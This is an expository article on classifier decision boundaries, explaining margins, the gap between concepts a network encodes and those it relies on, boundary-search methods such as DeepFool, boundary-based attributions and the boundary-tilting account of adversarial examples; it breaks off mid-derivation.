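# Finding the concepts a classifier actually relies on by studying its decision boundary

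## Decision boundaries, margins and concepts

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "melanoma" or "benign" for photographs of moles. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. It is easy to measure how often such a network is right, but much harder to find out which properties of the input its answers depend on. A network that detects melanoma may respond to the mole or to a ruler beside it. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) lists rulers, band-aids and surgical skin markings among the objects that have misled skin-cancer classifiers.

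A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. Changing an input alters the prediction only if the input crosses that boundary, so researchers study the boundary to learn what a classifier relies on. The boundary depends only on what affects the scores, whereas a network's internal activity can also contain a lot of information that has no effect on the prediction.

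### Scores and ties

For an input x, a neural network classifier computes a number f_k(x) for each class k, called the score (or logit), and predicts the class with the highest score. If three classes receive scores of 2.1, 1.8 and −0.5, the classifier predicts the first, which leads the second by 0.3. Only the differences between scores affect the prediction, since adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged.

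The boundary between classes k and l consists of the points where

f_k(x) = f_l(x), or equally f_k(x) − f_l(x) = 0.

*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) and *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) both use this definition. With more than two classes, it has to exclude some ties, because a tie between "cat" and "dog" doesn't affect the prediction where "horse" scores higher than both. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by counting only points where an arbitrarily small change can switch the prediction from one class of the pair to the other. The boundary of the whole classifier is then the union of the boundaries for all pairs. Lee and colleagues also point out that two models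 with similar accuracy can have very different boundaries, because a test set covers the space of possible inputs only sparsely.

The normal vector at each point of a smooth boundary is perpendicular to the boundary. It is the gradient of f_k − f_l, the direction along which the difference between the two scores changes fastest. A small step along the boundary keeps the two scores equal.

### Margins

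The margin of an example x is its distance to the decision boundary, which is the length of the smallest change δ for which f_k(x + δ) = f_l(x + δ). For a linear classifier, the margin has an exact formula. With two classes, a single score w·x + b replaces the difference f_k − f_l, where w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. The sign of the score decides the class, so the boundary is the flat surface w·x + b = 0.

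Adams, in *Classifying by Maximizing the Margin*, derives the distance in two steps. If p and q both lie on the boundary, then w·p = −b and w·q = −b, so w·(p − q) = 0. The weight vector is therefore perpendicular to every line within the boundary, which makes it the normal vector, and the shortest route from x to the boundary runs parallel to w. Let x0 be the point where that route meets the boundary, and let r be the distance travelled, with a sign for the side on which x lies:

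x = x0 + r · w / ||w||.

Taking the dot product of both sides with w gives w·x = −b + r||w||, because w·x0 = −b and w·w = ||w||². Hence r = (w·x + b) / ||w||, and the margin is

|w·x + b| / ||w||.

With w = (3, 4) and b = −5, for instance, the point (3, 4) has a score of 20. The length of w is 5, so the point lies 4 units from the boundary.

Multiplying w and b by ten would raise that score to 200 but leave the boundary, and so the distance, unchanged. The margin is therefore different from the score margin, which is the label (+1 or −1) times the score. The score margin is positive when the prediction is right, but it has to be divided by ||w|| to give a distance. Much of the literature uses "margin" for both, which *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) describes as a frequent source of confusion.

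The margin allows movement in any direction. A directional margin restricts the movement to a chosen direction or subspace, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues define it as the length of the smallest change within that subspace that alters the prediction. In the linear case it follows from the same reasoning. A step of length t along a unit vector u changes the score by t(w·u), so the boundary lies at a distance of

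|w·x + b| / |w·u|.

In the numerical example, this distance is 20/3, or about 6.7, along the first axis and 20/4 = 5 along the second. The shortest distance in any direction is 4, along the normal. In any direction perpendicular to w, the denominator is zero and moving never reaches the boundary.

Deep networks have curved decision boundaries. In *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) call the exact distance from a point to such a boundary intractable. In practice, researchers search for a nearby point where the predicted class changes, or treat the boundary as locally flat.

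### The boundary inside the network

Each layer of a network turns the previous layer's output into a new vector of activations, called the representation of the input at that layer, and the last layer turns the final representation into scores. The part of the network after any given layer can be treated as a classifier that takes representations as inputs and has its own decision boundary. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) defines a margin at every layer as the distance from an example's representation to this boundary, which is the set of representations that produce tied scores.

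A decision boundary can be much simpler in a network's final representation than in pixel space. The last step in most networks is linear, so the boundary between two classes is flat in the final representation, and its normal is the difference between their weight vectors. In pixel space, the same boundary may curve in thousands of dimensions.

Distances inside the network have an arbitrary scale. Jiang and colleagues point out that in a network with ReLU units, which pass positive values on unchanged and set negative ones to zero, multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant leaves every prediction unchanged. But if the constant is ten, all distances at the first of these layers become ten times as long. Jiang and colleagues correct for this by dividing each distance by a measure of the spread of activations at that layer. Without such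 a correction, we cannot meaningfully compare a margin of 3 in one network with a margin of 30 in another. Movement within a representation may also pass through points that correspond to no input.

### Encoded and relied-on concepts

A concept is a property of inputs that people can name, such as the presence of a ruler in a skin photograph. A classifier encodes a concept if one can read the concept's value from the classifier's activations. Researchers usually test this by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from those activations. The original classifier relies on a concept if changing the concept, with all else held fixed, changes the original classifier's predictions.

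A classifier can encode a concept without relying on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, notes that a representation may carry information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses.

A layer with only two activations, h1 and h2, is enough to show how this can happen. Suppose that h1 equals the raggedness of the mole's edge (concept A) and h2 equals the amount of ruler in view (concept B), each on a scale from 0 to 1. The rest of the network computes the score 2·h1 − 1 and predicts "melanoma" when the score is positive. A probe for A can just return h1, and a probe for B can just return h2. Both probes are perfect, so their accuracy doesn't reveal that the prediction depends only on A.

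An image with the representation (1, 0.8) has a score of 2·1 − 1 = 1. The weight vector is (2, 0), of length 2, so the margin is 1/2 = 0.5, and the nearest point on the boundary is (0.5, 0.8). The normal points along h1, so the directional margin along h1 is also 0.5. Changing h2 never brings the image closer to the boundary, and the score is still 1 whether h2 is 0 or 100. The classifier therefore relies on A, and B is encoded but doesn't affect the prediction.

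Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found the same gap in a real network. They trained a vision transformer, a network that keeps a separate vector of activations for each patch of an image, to count black shapes. Then they copied the activations of single patches from one image into the processing of another to see whether the predicted count would change. In the final layers, probes recovered the count with more than 90 percent accuracy from the patches containing shapes, yet copying those patches did not change the prediction. In the middle layers the probes did poorly, but copying one patch could change the prediction from 1 to 2. This was one model on an artificial task, but it is enough to show that we cannot infer from a probe's accuracy alone whether the activations it reads influence the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a related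 result for truthful and deceptive fact-checking, where many of the features with weight in a probe had little effect on the model's behaviour.

### When two concepts go together

In the two-coordinate example, we know the formula for the score. Someone examining a trained network usually has a dataset, a measure of accuracy and perhaps some probes, which may not show which concepts the network uses if those concepts are correlated. Suppose that in every available photograph the ragged moles have a ruler beside them and the smooth ones do not, so A and B are always both 1 or both 0. Consider three classifiers on the same representation, one using A, one using B and one using both equally.

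| A | B | Score 2·h1 − 1 | Score 2·h2 − 1 | Score h1 + h2 − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The data contain only the combinations in the first two rows, where the three classifiers give identical outputs, so their accuracy is identical too. Probes can't distinguish them either, because all three classifiers share one representation and any probe gives the same result for each. A probe trained to find the ruler may also pick out h1, the coordinate for the ragged edge, because h1 predicts the ruler as well as h2 does on these data. The first classifier's output predicts the ruler perfectly too, even though the ruler cannot affect it.

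A weaker correlation still distorts the measured importance of a concept. Rane and colleagues trained a skin-cancer network on photographs with no microscope lens in view, then examined it with sets of images into which they had pasted one. As they raised the correlation between the lens and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94, the importance that a linear probe assigned to the lens also rose, to as much as 12 percent of the total across all the concepts they tested. The network had not changed and could not have learned the lens as a sign of melanoma, so the rise came from the auditing dataset, the labelled examples used to examine it.

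The classifiers disagree on the last two rows of the table. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, call such examples "off-diagonal", because in a grid with one concept on each axis the correlated examples lie on the diagonal. They measure a classifier's accuracy over the whole grid once for each concept, using that concept as the correct label. They prove that if this accuracy is 1 for one concept, it is 1/L for every other, where L is the number of classes. In the table, the first classifier's accuracy is 1 when A is the label and 1/2 when B is. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends the same procedure. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) supplements conflicting examples with images in which one of the two cues is weak or absent. These methods all require someone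 to have thought of the concept in advance and to be able to obtain images in which it varies independently.

Directional margins show the same distinction from a single example. Starting at (1, 1), the first classifier has a boundary 0.5 away along h1 and no boundary along h2. The second has a boundary 0.5 away along h2 and none along h1. The third has a boundary 1 away along either axis, or about 0.71 away if both coordinates can change together. These margins are easy to measure because each concept has its own coordinate. In a trained network, a concept may be spread over hundreds of activations, so an investigator must first find the direction that represents it.

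### Adversarial examples, shortcuts and Clever Hans

The nearest point on the boundary is often unrelated to any concept. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, in a way that should not matter, so that the predicted class changes. Such examples exist because many ordinary inputs have very small margins. Paiton and colleagues looked for boundary crossings around images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In a network with ordinary training, they found about fifty mutually perpendicular directions that led across the boundary before the changes became noticeable. The classifier depends on those directions, but a person looking at the altered image might be unable to say what had changed.

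A shortcut, by contrast, is often easy to name. It is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses as its main example a classifier meant to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds appear in front of water more often, so the background is a useful clue, but it points to the wrong label when a landbird is pictured at a lake. Other shortcuts come from how people collected the data, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. Whether a feature counts as a shortcut also depends on the task. If the task were to classify habitats, the water would be a proper feature to use.

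A Clever Hans strategy reaches right answers through a shortcut that ordinary test accuracy does not reveal. It is named after a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Pfungst reported in *Clever Hans* that the horse tapped the number on a card correctly in 98 percent of tests when the questioner knew it, and in 8 percent when nobody present did. With large blinders on, Hans was right 89 percent of the time when he could see the questioner and 6 percent when he could not. He was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without realising it once the taps reached the number they expected. When the questioner knew the answer, the jerk came at the correct number, so accuracy alone could not show whether Hans was counting or reacting to the questioner. Pfungst separated the two by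 varying what the questioner knew and what Hans could see.

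## Finding the boundary near an input

Since deep networks have no exact formula for the distance to the decision boundary, researchers find boundary points by running the network on altered inputs. The simplest method starts from two examples that the network places in different classes. The straight line between them must cross the boundary, and the network's prediction at the midpoint shows which half to search next. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, halve the line ten times. If the two examples are at most 1 apart, this locates a boundary point to within 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.001.

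A point found this way may be far from both examples, and the change that leads to it mixes all their differences. To find out which small change would alter the prediction for a particular image, researchers look for the boundary point nearest to that image.

### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, introduced an algorithm that treats the network as linear around the current input, moves to where the boundary would then be, and repeats the calculation from there. Suppose that the network assigns the original image to class k. In the formulas that *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives, each round has four steps:

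1. For every other class l, compute the lead f_k(x) − f_l(x) and the vector w_l = ∇f_l(x) − ∇f_k(x), the direction in which l catches up with k fastest.
2. Divide each lead by the length of w_l. This estimates the distance to the boundary between k and l. Choose the class with the smallest estimate.
3. Move x by (lead / ||w_l||²) · w_l, a step whose length equals the estimated distance.
4. Stop if the predicted class has changed. Otherwise, start again from the new point.

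Suppose the score for class k is 3 higher than one rival's, and the gradient of the score difference has length 6. The estimated distance to the boundary with that rival is 3/6 = 0.5. A second rival's score is only 2 lower than class k's, but the gradient for that pair has length 2, so the estimated distance is 2/2 = 1. DeepFool therefore steps 0.5 towards the first rival, even though the second has a higher score.

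If the network were linear, that step would end exactly on the boundary. Suppose instead that the lead after moving a distance t along this line is 3 − 6t + 2t². At t = 0.5 the lead is 0.5 and falling at a rate of 4, so the next step is 0.5/4 = 0.125. The step after that is about 0.009, which brings the total to 0.634, the true crossing to three decimal places. In this example the steps keep shrinking and never cross the boundary. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a software version of DeepFool, includes a stopping rule for such vanishing updates among its settings.

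### Why a search gives only an upper bound

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes DeepFool as effective in practice but without any guarantee of finding the smallest change. The difficulty is easiest to see in networks with ReLU units, where each unit is either on or off at a given input, depending on whether its value is positive. All inputs with the same on/off pattern form a region with flat sides where the network is exactly linear. Finding the boundary inside one region is easy, but a network with n units can have as many as 2ⁿ patterns, and the nearest piece of boundary may lie in a different region from the input.

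Finding the nearest piece of the boundary exactly means proving that no smaller change to the input can alter the prediction. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, note that this problem is NP-hard for piecewise-linear networks, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

A network with two inputs and one ReLU unit is enough to mislead DeepFool. Let the lead of the predicted class be

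g(x₁, x₂) = 3 − x₁ − 4 · max(0, x₂ − 1).

At the origin the unit is off, the lead is 3 and its gradient is (−1, 0), so DeepFool moves 3 units along the first axis to (3, 0), where the two classes tie. When x₂ exceeds 1, the unit switches on and the lead becomes 7 − x₁ − 4x₂. The closest boundary point is in that region, at (0.41, 1.65), which is 1.70 from the origin. The boundary point DeepFool finds is almost twice as far away.

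If a search from an input reaches a point in another class, the boundary is no farther away than that point, because the straight line between the two must cross it. Part of the boundary may still be nearer. Wang and colleagues combined three search algorithms, called adversarial attacks, and kept the closest point that any of them found. For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance was 0.412 with one attack and 0.120 with two. The third attack did not reduce it further, but the true average could still be smaller.

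If every possible reply from a language model counts as a class, there are too many classes to list. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Potential Surface*, estimate that a Qwen-3 model with 8 billion parameters has about 10^169,790. They instead sample a limited number of replies to a prompt and compare the log-likelihoods of the two most likely replies in the sample. The prompt would be on the boundary if the two most likely of all possible replies had equal log-likelihoods, and the expected error from sampling shrinks as the number of samples grows. The difference in log-likelihoods shows how close two replies are to a tie, but it doesn't measure the prompt's distance from the boundary.

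### When the gradient points the wrong way

The gradient at an input is easy to compute, and many explanation methods use it to rank pixels by importance. In a linear classifier, the gradient is normal to the decision boundary. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the gradient is normal to the boundary that would exist if the linear function in the input's region applied everywhere. The nearest actual boundary may lie in another region and have a different orientation.

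In the two-input example, raising x₂ from 0 to 2 while x₁ stays at 0 changes the lead from 3 to −1, and so changes the prediction. The gradient at the origin makes x₂ appear irrelevant because it has no component along x₂. But the normal at the nearest boundary point is parallel to (1, 4), about 76 degrees away from the gradient's line.

Wang and colleagues prove a limit on how large this mismatch can be. Let g(x) now stand for the gradient of the score at x, and suppose that within a distance δ of x it never changes faster than a rate λ:

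||g(x′) − g(x)|| ≤ λ||x′ − x||.

If the nearest boundary point x′ lies within that distance and n is the gradient there, then

||n − g(x)|| ≤ λ||x′ − x||.

The gradient at the input is therefore a good guide when the boundary is near and the gradient changes slowly. With λ = 2 and a boundary 0.5 away, the two gradients differ by at most 1. If the gradient at the input has length 6, the angle between them is less than 10 degrees. In the two-input example, the gradient jumps by 4 at a distance of 1 from the origin, so λ must be at least 4 and the bound is about 6.8. This is larger than the length of either gradient, so the bound doesn't restrict their directions.

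Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, makes the gradient change more slowly. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Wang and colleagues measured the distance between the gradient at each image and the gradient at the boundary point they found for it. The distance averaged 8.48 for an ordinary network and 0.41 for one with strong adversarial training. Part of that drop may come from the gradients being shorter, since the distance depends on their lengths as well as their directions. Averaging gradients over many noisy copies of an image has a similar effect and takes less computation. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a one-layer network, the difference between the two gradients shrinks as the noise grows, and they saw the same trend in a deep network.

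### Explaining predictions with boundary gradients

Because the gradient at the input can be misleading, Wang and colleagues propose two attribution methods that start from the nearest boundary point x′. Attribution methods score each pixel by its contribution to the prediction.

The Boundary-based Saliency Map (BSM) is the gradient of the score f_c at x′, where c is the class predicted for the original input. This gradient is not always exactly normal to the decision boundary, because the normal depends on the difference between the two tied scores and BSM uses only one of them.

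Boundary-based Integrated Gradients (BIG) averages the gradients along the straight line from x′ to x, then multiplies the average, pixel by pixel, by the difference between the two points:

BIG(x) = (x − x′) · ∫₀¹ ∇f_c(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

In a ReLU network, each region the line crosses contributes its own gradient, weighted by the length of line inside it. For the lead g in the two-input example, BIG assigns 0.41 to x₁ and 2.59 to x₂. These values add up to 3, the size of the lead, and most of it goes to x₂, even though the gradient at the origin is zero in x₂.

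Wang and colleagues tested the methods on 1,500 ImageNet photographs in which people had drawn a box around the object. They used an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network. In the table, "overlap" is the area shared by the box and the pixels with positive attribution, divided by the total area they cover together. "Share inside" is the fraction of all positive attribution that falls within the box.

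| Method | Overlap, ordinary | Share inside, ordinary | Overlap, adversarial | Share inside, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the input | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| BSM | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Gradients averaged over noisy copies | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients from a fixed image | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Adversarial gradient integration | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
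| BIG | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.74 |

BIG did best or nearly best on every measure, but BSM did no better than the ordinary gradient. Wang and colleagues conclude that a single piece of boundary may not be enough to capture the relevant features. The search may also have hurt BSM's results, because it found a change of class for only 72 percent of images in the ordinary network and 74 percent in the adversarially trained one. For the rest, the software used the last point that its first attack reached, which was not across the boundary.

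A box around the object is also a poor test of what a classifier relies on. If a network recognises waterbirds by the water behind them, a correct explanation would highlight the water and score badly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some boxes miss relevant objects and others take in too much.

### Distance and curvature around an image

The nearest boundary point gives only one direction in which the prediction is fragile. To find their fifty perpendicular directions, Paiton and colleagues first searched for the smallest change that crosses the boundary, then repeatedly for the smallest boundary-crossing change perpendicular to all the previous ones. They kept pixel values between 0 and 1 so that every altered image was valid. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images that the networks classified correctly, ten from each class, and compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of two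 architectures, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70.

The boundary was only slightly farther away in later directions than in the first. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, that Paiton and colleagues report after changes of various lengths along the first and tenth directions.

| Length of change | Ordinary, 1st | Ordinary, 10th | Adversarial, 1st | Adversarial, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
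| 0 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 90.8 | 90.8 |
| 0.1 | 51.4 | 83.8 | 86.3 | 90.8 |
| 0.25 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 79.9 | 90.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 65.4 | 87.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 36.3 | 73.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 | 17.3 |

A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, alters each value by about 0.0045, or roughly one of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. A change this small along either direction changed nearly all of the ordinary network's predictions.

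Paiton and colleagues also searched for the boundary along random combinations of these directions. They drew 100 per image from the space spanned by the first few directions, then from spaces spanned by progressively more. The average distance to the boundary rose smoothly but more slowly than the number of dimensions, with most of the increase in the first few. They take this as evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or lie behind narrow spikes in the boundary. The averages exclude directions in which the boundary lay beyond the range of valid pixel values. For the ordinary network, this sometimes left as few as 40 percent of the sampled directions, so the boundary may be farther away in a typical direction than the averages suggest.

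Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary's principal curvatures, which describe how sharply a surface bends in each of a set of perpendicular directions along it. A flat surface has curvatures of 0, and a sphere of radius r has curvatures of 1/r in every direction. Calculating them requires second derivatives, so they trained networks with a smooth alternative to ReLU. They measured the curvatures at ten boundary points for each of 50 images. Every point had both positive curvatures, where the boundary bends towards the image, and negative ones, where it bends away. The boundary bent more sharply in the directions found by the search than in random ones.

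Paiton and colleagues test their formula on spheres and report that an earlier one, by Poole and colleagues, gives wrong curvatures. For a sphere of radius r in n dimensions, every error they list for the earlier formula equals 1/(nr). This is exactly the average error if that formula gives the right value for the n − 1 directions along the surface and zero for the normal direction. The earlier formula therefore seems to be right if one discards that zero.

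Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images and made it flatter. It had a much larger effect than the choice of architecture. It also tended to bring a wider variety of other classes close to each image, and these were not necessarily similar to the image's own class.

### How much boundary lies near the data

A different approach is to estimate the boundary's total area in a part of the input space. Burfitt and colleagues draw random points there and count how many lie within a small distance ε of the boundary. Those points lie in a thin layer that covers both sides of the boundary. The layer's volume is approximately 2ε times the boundary's area, so the fraction of points in it is roughly proportional to that area, even in thousands of dimensions.

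They test each point with an attack that takes a single step along the signs of the gradient. If the attack misses a nearby boundary, the point isn't counted, so the estimate is a lower bound. They note that the attack works poorly where gradients almost vanish, which happens far from the training data in networks trained for a long time. A difference between two networks could therefore partly reflect how well the attack works on each.

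Burfitt and colleagues trained ten networks at each of several dropout rates. Dropout randomly switches off units during training to reduce overfitting. In convolutional networks, the standard design for images, the amount of boundary around the training examples was smallest at or just before the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. The amount of boundary around points midway between classes generally grew with dropout. Fully connected networks, which have no built-in image structure, showed no such consistent pattern. The amount of boundary may help to predict accuracy, but it does not measure which way the boundary faces or which features a network uses.

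### When high sensitivity does not mark the boundary

Instead of searching for the boundary, one could look for inputs where the network is most sensitive, assuming that outputs change fastest near the boundary. *Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) examines when that assumption holds. It measures sensitivity with the finite-time maximum Lyapunov exponent, which comes from the study of dynamical systems. The exponent is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the network can stretch a tiny change in the input, divided by the number of layers. For a given number of layers, it is highest where the stretching factor is highest.

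They begin with two equally common classes whose examples form round Gaussian clouds of the same size. The ideal boundary is the flat surface halfway between the centres. Let r be the signed distance to it, and let α be the distance between the centres divided by the variance of each cloud. The ideal probability for one class is 1/(1 + e^(−αr)), and its sensitivity is

(α/4) · sech²(αr/2),

where sech² equals 1 at zero and falls towards 0 on both sides. With α = 2, the sensitivity is 0.5 on the boundary and about 0.21 at a distance of 1, so here high sensitivity does mark the boundary.

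Sensitivity can follow a different pattern when measured on the score before it is converted to a probability. If training minimises cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for classifiers, the ideal score is αr, and its sensitivity is α everywhere, including on the boundary. If training minimises squared error against labels of +1 and −1, the ideal score is tanh(αr/2), which is most sensitive on the boundary. Both scores give the same boundary, so the pattern of sensitivity depends on how the network was trained and where one measures it.

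With three classes, the boundary can be a local minimum of sensitivity. Panahi and colleagues place three such clouds at equal distances from each other and consider a point where two classes tie for the highest probability, a. The sensitivity of the probabilities falls on either side of the boundary if a is above about 0.379, and rises if a is lower, where the third class is nearly as likely. They trained a small network on such data and saw a minimum at a = 0.35 and a maximum at a = 0.40, as the theory predicts. In both cases the direction of greatest sensitivity was normal to the boundary, so the direction and strength of sensitivity have to be checked separately.

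Inside the network, sensitivity can come from information that has no effect on the prediction. Panahi and colleagues construct a representation with two coordinates, tanh(x₁) and tanh(2(x₁ − 1)), and a score that depends only on the first. The boundary is at x₁ = 0, where the representation's sensitivity is about 1.01. At x₁ = 1 it rises to 2.04 because the unused second coordinate changes rapidly there, while the score's sensitivity drops to 0.42. A sensitivity map of this layer would therefore highlight x₁ = 1, where the prediction does not change, because the layer encodes a feature that the classifier does not rely on.

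Sensitivity can also change while accuracy stays the same. In a small network trained to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, 19 percent of test points had a more sensitive representation than their nearest boundary points. Panahi and colleagues then trained a copy of the network to concentrate its sensitivity at the boundary, with a penalty for changing its scores. The share of such test points fell to 0.12 percent, and accuracy stayed at about 97 percent.

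### A normal vector does not name a concept

Even an exact normal vector is only a list of numbers, one for each colour value in the image, and a concept such as "ruler" has no fixed combination of pixels. A ruler may lie along the left edge of one photograph and diagonally across another, so adding it changes different pixels each time. A single normal can also mix a slight colour change with a faint texture and patterns that have no name.

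A heat map of the normal shows where the important pixels are, but not what about them matters to the classification. If the pixels around a dog's ear stand out, the network might be using the ear's shape, the texture of the fur or the contrast with the background. Paiton and colleagues found that changes that fool adversarially trained networks are sometimes easier to interpret. For instance, when their search changed images of ships so that the network classified them as cars, shapes resembling wheels appeared on the ships, though a person still had to recognise them as wheels.

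Researchers can narrow the possibilities by measuring the distance to the boundary separately for coarse and fine patterns in the image. To test a named concept, however, they need a vector that represents it. They usually look for one in the network's internal representations, where a ruler may produce similar activations regardless of its position in the photograph.

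## Boundary tilting as an explanation of adversarial examples

An image classifier can label almost every new photograph correctly and still have a decision boundary so close to each one that a change too small to see alters the prediction. Boundary tilting is one explanation for this. Real images vary a lot in some directions of input space and hardly at all in others. A boundary that tilts in a direction where images hardly vary can still separate the classes correctly, but it passes very close to the images. The smallest changes that cross it then have little to do with what distinguishes the classes.

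*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) proposed boundary tilting to replace the linear explanation, which most researchers accepted at the time.

### The linear explanation

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in 2013 and suggested that these inputs lie in pockets of very low probability, spread through input space as densely as the rational numbers among the reals. Such pockets would require an extremely non-linear network. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue instead that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear.

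Their argument starts with a linear classifier whose score for an image x with n pixel values is w·x. An attacker may change each value by at most ε, an amount too small to notice. A change η alters the score by w·η, and the choice that raises the score most is

η = ε · sign(w),

which raises every pixel with a positive weight and lowers every pixel with a negative one. If the weights have an average size of m, the score rises by εmn. With ε and m both at 0.01, that is 0.01 for an image with 100 pixel values, but about 15 for an ImageNet photograph with 150,528. Many changes that are negligible on their own add up to a large one.

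Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. They therefore replace w with the gradient of the training loss J, which gives the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇J(x)).

They tested it on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.25, the error rate of a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s rose from 1.6 to 99 percent. A deep network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered images.

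The linear explanation also accounts for transfer, the fact that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. If different networks learn roughly the same linear function, the same change to an input should lead them all to the same wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a deep network and tested them on two shallow classifiers. When the deep network and a linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same class 84.6 percent of the time. When the deep network and a radial basis function network, whose units respond only near particular points, were both wrong, they agreed 54.3 percent of the time.

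### Do the objections succeed?

Tanay and Griffin object that this argument accounts for the change in the score but not the score itself. If images have more pixels but the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions, w·x also grows in proportion to n. The ratio of the change to the score stays constant, so extra pixels should not make the classifier more fragile.

To test this, they enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation and added a little noise to both versions. They then trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that maximizes the margin around its boundary, on each version. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7 percent. Moving 99 percent of the test digits across the boundary took a change of length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly over the image, each change is about 0.16 per pixel, even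 though the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

The ratio stays constant only if the new pixels resemble the old ones. Interpolated pixels mostly repeat their neighbours, so their contributions to the score add up just as the attacker's changes do. If the pixel values instead had size 1 and their contributions had random signs, the contributions would partly cancel and the score would typically be about m√n. The attack would still change the score by εmn, so its relative effect would be ε√n, which for ε = 0.05 is 1.4 in the small images and 10 in the large ones. The experiment therefore shows that more dimensions don't always make a classifier more fragile, though they can when the pixels' contributions partly cancel.

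Tanay and Griffin also construct a linear problem without any adversarial examples. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels, and its left half is random noise. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. An SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class assigns weights near zero to the pixels on the left and equal weights to those on the right. If each weight on the right is m, a black half contributes 0 to the score, a white half contributes 5,000m, and the boundary lies at 2,500m. Changing every pixel on the right by ε changes the score by 5,000mε, so the image reaches the boundary at ε = 0.5, however many pixels there are. Its right half is then grey, and a person would also place it between the two classes.

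This example disproves the statement by Goodfellow and colleagues that linear behaviour in high dimensions is "sufficient to cause adversarial examples". It doesn't disprove their more cautious claim that a linear model *can* have them if its input has enough dimensions. The linear explanation provides no way to predict which problems will be affected and how badly.

The MNIST results show the same gap. The change of 0.25 per pixel that fooled the linear classifier is plainly visible, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues fooled GoogLeNet, a deep network trained on ImageNet, with a change of 0.007. The change for GoogLeNet also resembles fine noise, while the one for the digits looks roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, which Tanay and Griffin consider a meaningful difference between the classes. An explanation based on the digits may therefore not apply to deep networks.

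*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) divides the straight path from an image to its fast-gradient-sign version into the pieces on which the network is exactly linear. The path crosses many pieces, and it tends to cross more of them per unit length than paths in random directions do. This contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around the image. However, neighbouring pieces can have very similar gradients, so a network with many pieces may still be close to linear.

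### Mirror images and the deviation angle

Tanay and Griffin start from the data manifold, the low-dimensional region of input space in which real examples lie. A classifier's boundary has to divide this region correctly, but it also extends beyond the region, where no examples constrain its position. If the boundary there lies close to the data, a small change to an example can move it across. Random noise of the same size rarely does, because very little of it is in the direction of the boundary. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so a random change typically moves it only about 1/55 of the change's length along any given direction.

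To make this precise for a linear classifier, let c be the boundary's normal vector, scaled to length 1. The score d(x) = x·c + c₀ is then the distance from x to the boundary, with a sign for the side. The mirror image of x is its reflection in the boundary,

m(x) = x − 2d(x)c,

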